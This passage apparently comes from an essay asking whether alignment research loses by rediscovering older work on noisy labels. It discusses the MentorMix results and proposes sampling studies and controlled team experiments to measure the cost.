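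Pretraining can also reduce a remedy's benefit, as older experiments had already shown. In the Mini-ImageNet experiments, MentorMix's gain on random flips shrank from 12.6 points to 1.9 when the network started from pretrained weights. With pretrained weights, it still gained 8.2 points on the car photos, so pretraining doesn't always make a remedy unnecessary. But large gains in networks trained from scratch are a poor basis for predicting gains in language models.

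### What would show a net loss

Nobody seems to have measured whether rediscovery harms alignment research more than it helps. Musgrave and colleagues measured the effect of unfair comparisons, and the citation studies measured the age of references. We can't tell from either how much work researchers would have saved by knowing the older results, or how many useful variations they would have missed by following them.

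Experts could take a random sample of post-training papers and search for earlier versions of each method. For every match, they would estimate how long the search took, how much computing the earlier paper could have saved, and whether the newer paper found anything the earlier one had missed. Random sampling would avoid the bias of a hand-picked list, but the savings would remain guesses because nobody can observe what the researchers would have done if they had known about the older paper.

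An experiment could answer that more directly. Two groups of teams would get the same noisy preference data and computing budget, but only one group would get a guide to the older research. The final test would use kinds of label error that neither group had seen. Using AI agents like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment could make this affordable. But the agents' training data probably includes many of the older papers, so the group without the guide would already know some of the research, and the measured benefit of the guide would be too low. Human teams would have the same problem to a lesser degree.
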